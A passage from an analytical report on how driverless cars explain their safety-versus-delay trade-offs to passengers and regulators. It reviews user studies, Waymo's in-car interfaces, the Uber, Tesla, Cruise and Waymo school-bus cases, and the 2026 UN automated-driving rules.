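Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising that viewers lost confidence in the driving when the driving had not changed, but the viewers' reaction may have been reasonable. If the explanation is faithful, "a cyclist is crossing" means that the planner misidentified a pedestrian as a cyclist, and a passenger has good reason to worry. If a separate process writes the sentence, the planner may have identified the pedestrian correctly. The viewers couldn't tell which kind of explanation they were hearing. Neither could a passenger in a car with a learned driving model, whose stated reasons may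 have little to do with the path it takes.

The size of the drop is probably specific to this experiment, because watching the same scene three times makes a wrong explanation hard to miss. The study shows that errors do harm, but it had no version without explanations, so it couldn't test whether accurate ones help. When acting on a wrong description would have caused an accident, satisfaction and confidence were each about half a point lower than for other wrong descriptions.

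### Comfort, effort and understanding

*Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, interviewed 17 licensed drivers after showing them three short videos filmed from inside a self-driving car. Five heard what the car was doing, five heard why, five heard both, and two heard neither.

Those who heard both were the most content, the opposite of what Koo and colleagues found. This is probably because the interviewees had nothing else to do, whereas Koo's students had to steer while they listened. A passenger in a driverless taxi is more like the interviewees. But three interviewees said that words and pictures together could be too much on a busy city street.

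Shorter messages did not always take less effort to understand. Four of the five people who heard only actions said they had to work out the reasons for themselves, and three of the five who heard only reasons had to work out what the car would do. One of the two who heard nothing compared the experience to being kidnapped. With groups this small, the interviews are better for finding out what can go wrong with a message than for ranking the alternatives.

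A few interviewees also wanted to know the car's priorities, such as whether it was putting safety, efficiency or the passenger's comfort first, which none of the messages included. Others wanted to know the consequences of a decision, such as how much longer a detour would take. Together, these two requests come close to a request for the trade-off.

Fewer experiments have tested whether explanations improve people's understanding than whether people like them. Neither Omeiza and colleagues nor Kaufman and colleagues tested what people had understood about the car's decisions. An earlier study by Omeiza's group compared types of explanation, and *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* reports that the "why not" type helped people's understanding most. That is encouraging for explaining trade-offs, which calls for contrastive explanations like these.

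In the doctoral thesis *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, Schneider (2025) tested messages delivered through light, sound, text and augmented reality, measuring first-time passengers' understanding, experience, and sense of safety and control. The messages had a positive influence in three experiments, but in the fourth, where the car had minor failures, Schneider concluded that transparency had reached its limits and that another remedy was needed. Schneider deliberately excluded trust, so the thesis doesn't show whether it rose along with the other measures.

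### Before, during or after

The clearest result on timing is that explanations raised trust only if they came before the car acted. University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes the experiment, in which an automated car met situations such as a swerving vehicle or an approaching police car. The car explained its plan beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission to act. More information did not always increase trust or reduce anxiety and mental effort, although the researchers had expected it to.

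The participants were drivers, so part of the benefit may have come from being ready to take over. A taxi passenger can't take over, but advance notice can still keep them from being frightened. One person in Omeiza's simulator study wanted to be told about a stop a few metres before it happened, to know that the car was planning it.

Before the taxi crosses the solid line, it has time to explain why. If it stays behind the cyclist, it should explain as it slows down, or the passenger could spend 40 seconds at 15 km/h wondering what is happening. Hard braking leaves no time to explain beforehand, so the reason has to follow immediately. An explanation after the trip may do little for trust, but it can still help a passenger who wants to complain about a close pass and needs to know what the car did and why.

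Speech reaches a passenger who is looking at a phone, but it also interrupts one who is asleep or talking. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, cites findings that speech can increase trust and make the car seem more like a person, and that people receive messages differently when they are busy. The human-factors interviewees had mixed feelings about speech. Some thought it could be annoying on its own, and four wanted it combined with visuals such as a map or arrows. Speech therefore suits the few urgent messages, and the screen suits those that stay true for a while, such as "waiting behind a cyclist". The car can give the figures behind a decision when someone asks for them.

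Few people would want to hear about every decision. In Omeiza's specific rides, the voice spoke about once every 12 seconds, and some participants found it repetitive. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* reports a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes need explaining and saw less need in ordinary driving. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 270 participants that compared following another vehicle, changing lanes and emergency braking. Participants were more satisfied with explanations for emergency braking, whichever style of explanation they received.

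*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study of people's views on driverless taxis, leaves the thresholds and triggers for explanations to future research. It does not conclude that the car should explain itself only when it does something alarming or unexpected, though that would be a natural inference.

Surprise is an unreliable trigger for explanations. A taxi that waits behind a cyclist puzzles its passenger, but one that passes with 0.8 m to spare may seem to be making good progress. Passengers are least likely to question the trade-offs that benefit them, which are the ones that leave somebody else worse off. So the car should also give an explanation when it departs from a road rule or saves time by putting another person at more risk, since a passenger may not notice either.

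### Passengers with different needs

Participants in Omeiza's experiment had a stronger wish to take over after the half-wrong messages than after the vague ones, but none of them could. A passenger in the back of a real driverless taxi can't reach the pedals or wheel either, but can call the support line or ask the car to pull over. A message about an unexpected stop should therefore include what the passenger can do, which matters less in a car with a driver.

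Disabled passengers are largely missing from this research. The human-factors study included only people who reported no visual or hearing impairment, so its advice to combine speech with pictures is based entirely on people who can use both. A blind passenger can't see an animated map and a deaf passenger can't hear a spoken warning, so the car has to give each essential message in full, including the action and the reason for it, both aloud and on screen. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* also discusses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but mainly because it can make monitoring an automated car harder, which a taxi passenger doesn't have to do. For a taxi passenger with the disorder, it matters more whether they notice a brief message at all.

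Anxious passengers are harder to design for because they don't all want the same thing. The two interviewees who heard no explanations were frightened by the silence, while others found a stream of information stressful. The obvious solution is to let passengers choose the amount of detail, and some interviewees suggested shorter or optional explanations for people who had got used to the car. Explanations should stay accurate at every setting, because a passenger who chooses fewer messages hasn't agreed to be misled, for example by being told that a close pass was a wide one.

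### What Waymo shows its passengers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has long shown its passengers a live picture of the road. Built In's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* describes a screen facing the back seat with an animated 3D view of the surrounding cars, traffic lights and pedestrians. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public education campaign linked to Waymo, the interface should help passengers understand what the car is doing.

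Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, points out that displays like this may show what the car perceives and the path it plans to take, but passengers can't use them to answer "why", "why not" or "what if" questions. When the taxi is behind the cyclist, the screen could show the passenger that the car has detected the cyclist, which is useful, but not whether the taxi is waiting because of the solid line, the oncoming traffic or the width of the gap.

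The newest version does not fill that gap. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces redesigned screens for the new Ojai vehicle, with a "Calm Mode" that dims the display and shows very little about the trip. A new voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini model, can adjust the temperature, answer general questions and pass on a request to pull over. It has no access to real-time driving data, so it cannot tell passengers why the car has just crossed a line. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) confirms that the assistant works entirely independently of the driving system.

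The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions for an earlier version of the assistant, which Waymo had not yet released, in the code of Waymo's app. Her *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* describes more than 1,200 lines of rules. Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in car assistant* (2025) reports that the rules told the assistant not to explain, confirm, deny or comment on real-time driving actions. If a passenger who was running late asked it to go faster, the model answer was that it could not control the speed, that the driving system was ensuring "a safe and smooth ride", and that it could check the arrival time. Under these rules, the assistant would not have explained to a passenger why the taxi had just crossed a solid line.

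This caution is sensible because an assistant without access to the planner's data would have to guess, and a fluent guess is worse than a refusal. The released assistant may also have different instructions. But withholding the data from the assistant is a design decision, and the car's planner must hold at least some of the information a passenger would want.

Waymo's help pages come a little closer to stating a trade-off. On one that was online in 2024, Waymo tells passengers that its cars follow the rules and are courteous to other road users, and that the service's "extra time and care" may affect pickup and travel times. The page describes a gain and a loss but doesn't quantify either. It covers only the case where the passenger gives something up for others, not the case where a car accepts a little more risk to a cyclist to save a minute.

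Waymo's pages about interruptions are vaguer. One explanation it gives for an unexpected stop is that the car "just needs a moment to decide how to proceed". On another page, Waymo says the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when it determines that to be safest, but doesn't mention the drivers stuck behind it. This evidence covers only Waymo, and other companies' taxis may show passengers more or less.

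### The cyclist in one sentence

With the weights used earlier, the taxi crosses the solid line. Compared with following the cyclist, it saves 60 seconds, adds 2 units of risk and breaks a rule. A version for the passenger could be:

"Crossing the solid line to pass the cyclist saves about a minute but is riskier than waiting."

This message takes about seven seconds to say, so the taxi would have to start speaking before it moves out. The message gives the action, the alternative, the benefit and the drawback, and it avoids the misleading "I decided".

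A maker could easily write a friendlier sentence: "Moving over to give the cyclist plenty of room." This truthfully explains why the taxi didn't squeeze past, but it omits that the taxi didn't wait because waiting would have caused a delay. By choosing to explain only the alternative that makes the car look good, a maker can faithfully answer one question when a passenger, and certainly the cyclist, would have asked another.

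The franker version also has weaknesses. "Riskier" doesn't specify who bears the risk, so a nervous passenger may take it as a warning about their own safety. It also doesn't indicate how large the risk is. In the invented figures, the risk triples from 1 unit to 3, but the chance of a collision could still be tiny. Passengers who ask for more detail should therefore be told the estimated chance of a collision, who would be hurt, and the 1.5 m gap.

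If the taxi used the priority order instead, it would stay behind the cyclist, and the sentence would be simpler: "Waiting about a minute behind the cyclist because crossing the solid line is not allowed here." Most passengers would probably find this explanation easier to accept, even though they would be the ones delayed.

### Reassurance without information

A sceptic could say that these explanations are mostly for show because they can soothe passengers without informing them, and a fair amount of evidence supports that view. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which carry no real information, had similar positive effects to real ones. In the human-factors interviews, ten of the 17 people discussed the quality of the car's voice, and many associated a human-sounding voice with greater trust, although the voice has no bearing on how the car treats cyclists.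 Jin and colleagues compared factual explanations with ones written to appeal to the emotions, and concluded that the emotional ones were valuable.

Techyes' *Waymo is working on a google gemini powered in car ai assistant* quotes a script for nervous passengers from Waymo's unreleased assistant. The assistant would acknowledge that the ride can feel different and assure the passenger that the car "sees all around" and "is designed to maintain a safe distance from everything it sees". The second claim describes what the designers intended, so the assistant could have made it even during a pass at 0.8 m.

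Soothing messages can calm passengers just as well in an unsafe car, or in one that is safe for its passenger but not for cyclists. Comfort is a legitimate design goal, and one defence of these messages is that they do no harm in a safe car, since a passenger who cannot take over gains nothing by worrying. But passengers have more influence than this assumes. They can end the trip, report what happened, or use a different service next time, and they may be the only witnesses to a close pass apart from the cyclist.

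Passengers also can't be relied on to catch misleading explanations. Kaufman's viewers judged false ones harshly, but those errors were easy to see, since anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Passengers can't see whether the weight on delay decided a manoeuvre, so they would probably not notice a false account of a trade-off and would be satisfied with it.

The better reply to the sceptic is to change what experiments measure. Instead of asking whether people feel safe, researchers can show them some good decisions and some bad ones and check whether an explanation helps to tell them apart:

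discrimination = share of good decisions accepted − share of bad decisions accepted

Suppose, with invented numbers, that passengers who hear a soothing message accept 90% of the good passes and 85% of the bad ones, while those who hear the trade-off accept 80% and 30%. The soothing message would do better in a satisfaction survey because passengers who hear it accept more passes of both kinds. But its discrimination score, the difference between the two rates, is only 5 percentage points, compared with 50 for the trade-off sentence. The trade-off sentence is therefore far more informative, though it causes some unnecessary worry about good passes. The acceptance rates for good and bad passes are both worth reporting, since a message that made people reject everything would also be useless.

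Researchers must define a bad decision before running such a test. They can use cases that hardly anyone would defend, such as passing at 0.8 m when the other lane is empty. They can also give participants a set of priorities and ask whether the car followed those priorities, as Sukkerd and colleagues did with their indoor robot.

The main passenger experiments could not have measured this, because the driving they analysed was always good. Omeiza and colleagues made sure the car's mistakes in perception never affected its driving. Kaufman and colleagues left three scenes out of their analysis because of driving faults such as speeding, cutting across the centre line in a turn and failing to yield properly. Two of the three involved a stopped cyclist. Leaving them out was correct for a study of explanation errors, but a test of discrimination would need scenes like these.

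Experiments on explanations of trade-offs are rarer still. The messages that Koo, Omeiza, Kaufman and their colleagues used gave an action, a reason or both, and none of the published examples mentions what the car gave up. One of Kaufman's scenes shows the car crossing the midline to overtake a slow vehicle, which is nearly the taxi's situation, but the explanations covered only what the car was doing and why. The robot experiment tested statements of what a plan gained and lost, but not in traffic. A comparable taxi experiment would put passengers behind the cyclist, vary both the manoeuvre and the explanation, and ask a second group to judge the same passes from the bicycle.

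## What have undisclosed trade-offs led to?

Suppose a bystander films the taxi passing the cyclist with 0.8 m to spare. The film alone can't show why the taxi passed so close. An engineer may have set the weight on delay high enough to make it squeeze past, which would be a deliberate trade-off. The taxi may have learned to pass this closely from human drivers in its training data, without anyone at the company deciding that it should, which would be an emergent trade-off. Or it may have aimed for 1.5 m and misjudged the gap, which would be a defect, a failure to do what its makers intended.

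A maker can disclose a deliberate trade-off in advance because somebody chose it. It can find an emergent trade-off only by testing the car's behaviour, and it may not know about a defect until something goes wrong. Crashes, recalls and press reports have exposed decisions at Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo that the companies could have disclosed earlier, though some of these cases also involved defects.

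### Uber's one-second pause

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents.)

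| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any hard braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

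Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second pause, which applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not warn her that the pause had begun. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It therefore fixed Cooper and Levy's "movable dial" between speed and certainty at a one-second delay, accepting slower responses in real emergencies in return for fewer needless maneuvers.

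A related setting made the pause more dangerous. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the one-second pause, the car would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The limit on jerk also made the braking build up slowly. By a rough calculation, braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph under that limit, and by about 16 mph under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, with the same maximum braking. Disclosing only the pause would therefore have left out a good part of the trade-off.

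Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems before Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

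Uber's engineers knew about all of these settings, and Volvo knew that its own system was off. Arizona did not require a statement of compliance from companies testing with an operator on board, so Uber did not file one. The public learned of the braking policy two months after the crash, when the NTSB released its first findings. Streetsblog California (2018) quoted Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB's full report in November 2019 gave the details of the pause, which show that the car could still brake hard in some emergencies.

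Streetsblog California also cited the journalist Timothy Lee, who suggested that Uber was trading safety for a more comfortable ride and was in a hurry to carry paying passengers. Comfort may well have been a motive, but needless emergency braking is also dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. These collisions show that braking for a false alarm could have injured someone, though they don't show that the test cars had braked needlessly.

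Uber could have disclosed its policy in one sentence: "In an emergency, the car waits one second before braking hard, and it will not brake hard if a crash has become unavoidable." Anyone responsible for the test programme would then have seen how much depended on the operator's attention. The NTSB found that the operator was looking at her phone and probably could have reacted in time if she had been watching the road. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. It accepted that a system under development can reasonably suppress an action briefly, but concluded that Uber's decision not to have the car brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

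The pause, the refusal and the disabled Volvo system were all deliberate trade-offs. The software's failure to predict Herzberg's path was closer to a defect. The software discarded an object's previous movements every time it changed the object's classification. It also didn't assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians.

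After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the pause was pointless at the higher speed.

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's trade-off is the easiest to classify because the company described it in detail. Its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software steered, accelerated and braked, but a human driver had to supervise, so the car was not driverless. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the software had a "rolling stop" feature that let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

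The driver first had to enable the feature in the software's profile settings. The car would then roll through the junction only if visibility was good, no road into it had a speed limit above 30 mph, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it stopped completely.

Tesla's filing doesn't give a reason for the feature. Presumably it was meant to save time and make the ride smoother, as it does for the many people who drive this way. It saved little time, since braking from 5.6 mph to a standstill and pulling away again adds only a second or two, and it somewhat reduced protection for people the car's sensors had missed. The conditions covered only road users the software had detected, whereas a complete stop also gives an undetected cyclist time to get clear and the car another chance to detect them.

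Drivers who turned on the setting had some notice that their car would behave differently, but the pedestrians at the junction did not. Tesla released the feature in October 2020. The filing records two meetings about it with the regulator NHTSA in January 2022. Tesla decided on a recall the day after the second, and disabled the feature with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the feature.

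Tesla reported on the official form that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, also calls the rolling stop a "defect". That was the correct legal term, but the feature was working as Tesla had designed it. Someone who read only the word "defect" would probably think a malfunction had kept the car from stopping.

The filing is a good model of disclosure because it gives the speed and every condition. Tesla could have published a shorter version for the public in 2020: "With this setting on, the car may roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detects nobody nearby." Tesla would still have needed to explain why it thought the time saved was worth the risk.

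A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a much larger recall of 362,758 Teslas, again partly because the cars did not always come to a complete stop. This doesn't prove that Tesla made the same choice again. A car can roll through a stop sign because an engineer wrote a rule that allows it, because it learned from drivers who do it, or because it failed to recognise the junction.

### Cruise's pullover and what the company left out

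On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the taxi moved again. After a collision, the software selected a manoeuvre meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". In many cases the car would pull out of traffic and in others stay still, depending on factors such as where the impact was. This time the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and selected the manoeuvre for pulling over.

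The case combines a deliberate trade-off with a defect. Pulling over after a collision clears the road for other drivers and may help an ambulance get through, but it means moving a car whose software may have misidentified what it hit. Cruise chose to accept that risk in some kinds of collision. The defect was that the software misidentified this collision, and the update Cruise developed would have kept the taxi still.

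Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the defect. Cruise estimated that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million in total. But the company could have disclosed long before the crash that, after some collisions, the car pulls over without confirming that nobody is underneath it. A regulator who read that could have asked what would happen if somebody was.

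After the crash, Cruise failed to disclose the much simpler fact that the taxi had moved. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a Californian regulator. At 3:45 a.m. on the night of the crash, a Cruise director posted in the company's chat that the taxi had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

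The staff who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that had blamed their car for the first impact. They kept telling journalists and officials, correctly, that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but they left out what their own car did next, an omission that can mislead as badly as a false statement.

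According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, NHTSA required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report that afternoon and from another one ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from the company. A sentence such as "After stopping, the car moved forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath" would have been enough to disclose the dragging.

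California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also had to give the regulator summaries of any software updates expected to affect how its cars drive, which is close to a duty to report new trade-offs. In November 2024, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

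Despite the penalties, the evidence that Cruise meant to deceive anyone is mixed. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm did not interview the officials who had attended the briefings. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission came in a settlement rather than a verdict after a trial, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole affair was a mistake.

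### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's taxis used to be known in San Francisco for extreme politeness. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported in late 2025 that this had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

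Ludwick's example closely resembles the taxi behind the cyclist. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. If a delivery truck stops in the lane, the driver behind it cannot obey both rules. Most people would cross the line to pass the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

This is a good argument, because a planner that always put not crossing the line ahead of avoiding delay would wait behind the truck until its driver came back, and so would everyone behind it. One regular passenger told Bindley about being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Most of the experts in the Delft interviews who said what the car *should* do behind the cyclist also favoured overtaking.

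Caution can do more harm when many cars exercise it at once. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes images of driverless taxis blocking one another when San Francisco's traffic signals failed in December 2025. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check to make the safest choice. One such request seems prudent, but many at once can exceed what the remote staff can handle, and the waiting cars then block the road. Sudden caution can also cause crashes. Cruise recalled its software because unexpected braking could lead a vehicle close behind to hit the car, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

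But Waymo's argument doesn't explain everything people saw its cars do. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of them despite a sign forbidding it. A remote operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. At a four-way stop, another Waymo moved off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling, and no conflict between road rules explains this last lapse. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, said a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, and guessed that the company had made the software more aggressive.

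The passenger who had once been stuck was happier because she could now use Waymo for trips downtown, although some gaps made her think "Ooh that was really close". Schreiber, however, had been frightened. Neither of them had chosen the change, and both had to infer it from how the cars moved.

These anecdotes don't show how often the cars behave this way or whether anyone is less safe as a result. Waymo told Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That figure is relevant to the service's overall safety, but it cannot show the effect of the change because it doesn't compare the cars before and after.

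Ludwick disclosed more about trade-offs than companies usually do in their statements, giving the direction of the change and a reason for it but none of the limits. A more useful disclosure would be: "Our cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped vehicle when the other lane is clear, and start moving sooner after a pedestrian has passed in front." Waymo would need to confirm the second half, which is based on one pedestrian's account, and add the minimum gaps and the date of the update.

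The cars were deliberately made more assertive, but the individual incidents are harder to classify. Ludwick would not comment on specific cases of rule-breaking, so it is unclear whether the U-turn was an intended exception, a side effect of training or a missed sign.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo had driven round a stopped bus in Georgia. In its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA estimated that 2,000 cars used the same system.

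When Waymo announced a recall in December, its public statement described the problem as "appropriately slowing and stopping in these scenarios" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is much clearer. In certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Based on the filing, Waymo could have warned parents in one sentence that its cars may stop for a school bus and then drive on while children are still crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded a case in which a car did this.

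Waymo had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and considered the fix sufficient. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that it declined. This was also a trade-off, made by the company's managers rather than the car's planner. They kept the service available and accepted the risk that the fix might not work.

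Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued after the recall and that Austin's school district had documented 23 in total by late January 2026. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. The same day, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) noted that the child had minor injuries and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The collision may have been unrelated to the school-bus problem, but choosing how fast a car passes a school at drop-off time also involves a trade-off between delay and risk.

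In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo said it had completed a software fix. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That would be encouraging if it reflects the cars' behaviour, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

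On present evidence, the school-bus problem is best described as a defect, because Waymo intended its cars to wait and they didn't. But this classification is uncertain. Waymo's description of the defect also mentions features designed to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", so a deliberate effort to keep out of the way may have contributed. The problem also persisted after the fix, so it may come from something the software learned rather than from one faulty instruction. For example, a car might have learned from ordinary traffic that it can usually go round a vehicle that has been stationary for a while. That would make the problem an emergent trade-off, but so far this explanation is only a guess.

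The two stories became public within weeks of each other, but that is weak evidence that the new assertiveness was to blame. A timid car with the same fault could also have set off too early. To test the connection, investigators could run the older and newer versions of the software through the same simulated encounters with a bus. If only the newer version sets off early, they could restore the old settings one at a time to see which one matters.

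None of these companies' cases is a confirmed emergent trade-off, perhaps more because emergent trade-offs are hard to find than because they are rare. Investigators could find Uber's one-second braking delay and Tesla's 5.6 mph rolling-stop limit because engineers had chosen those numbers, but a learned behavior may have no such number to find.

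## What must regulators be told?

Uber, Tesla and Cruise could have described their driving policies to regulators well before a crash or a recall forced them to. As of late 2026, many authorities can demand evidence that a driverless car is safe, and reports when something goes wrong. Rules that require a maker to state how it weighs safety against delay, comfort and the law are much harder to find.

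### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes common technical rules for vehicles adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the two sets have the same technical requirements but enter national law differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries write into their own law, and it also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

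Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the template automatically binds anyone yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of the template into national law, but may decline if it gives its reason in writing.

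In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The table lists the main duties as described by AUTOCRYPT, UN News (2026) and Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that commented on the draft. The last column applies them to the taxi behind the cyclist.

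| Duty on the maker | What it involves | What an authority might learn about the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures for managing safety over the system's whole life | Who may change the penalty for crossing a line |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the system drives safely within its limits | Why the maker thinks crossing is safe enough |
| Credible testing | Proof that simulations and other tests are realistic | How often the simulated taxi crosses |
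| Data recorder | Data from around safety-related events | What the taxi did before hitting a cyclist |
| In-service reporting | Prompt notice of critical events, and periodic reports of trends | Collisions, and perhaps a rise in close passes |

An authority may also run its own tests to confirm the maker's claims. But neither NHTSA's list of the draft's contents nor Consumer Reports' fuller account of the draft's duties mentions a requirement that the maker state how it ranks safety, traffic flow, comfort and legality. A maker might explain its ranking in the safety case if the argument depends on it. It could also argue that each manoeuvre is safe enough without explaining why the car prefers one to another.

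The rules require several of these values at once. According to Consumer Reports, the draft's requirements include obeying traffic rules, avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic and preventing collisions. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, also lists obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions. The taxi can't fully satisfy all three, because each of its options falls short on one of them.

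The clause on disruption, paragraph 6.1.2.3, comes closest to setting safety against traffic flow. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed in April to clarify it. Under the proposal, joining a main road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn would count as normal driving, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. The proposal covers these easy cases but doesn't indicate how long a car may hold up traffic behind a cyclist, so one maker could cite the clause to justify crossing after 64 seconds and another could wait ten minutes and call that reasonable.

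### The competent and careful driver

The overall standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In the Delft interviews, experts disagreed about whether to overtake the cyclist, though they could all claim to know what such a driver does. Traffic law leaves human drivers some discretion here, and a manufacturer has to turn that discretion into settings.

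Under a proposed revision of the official guidance, makers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, allowing for national differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess it against a list of behaviours, or do both. The guidance does not treat any of these approaches as better.

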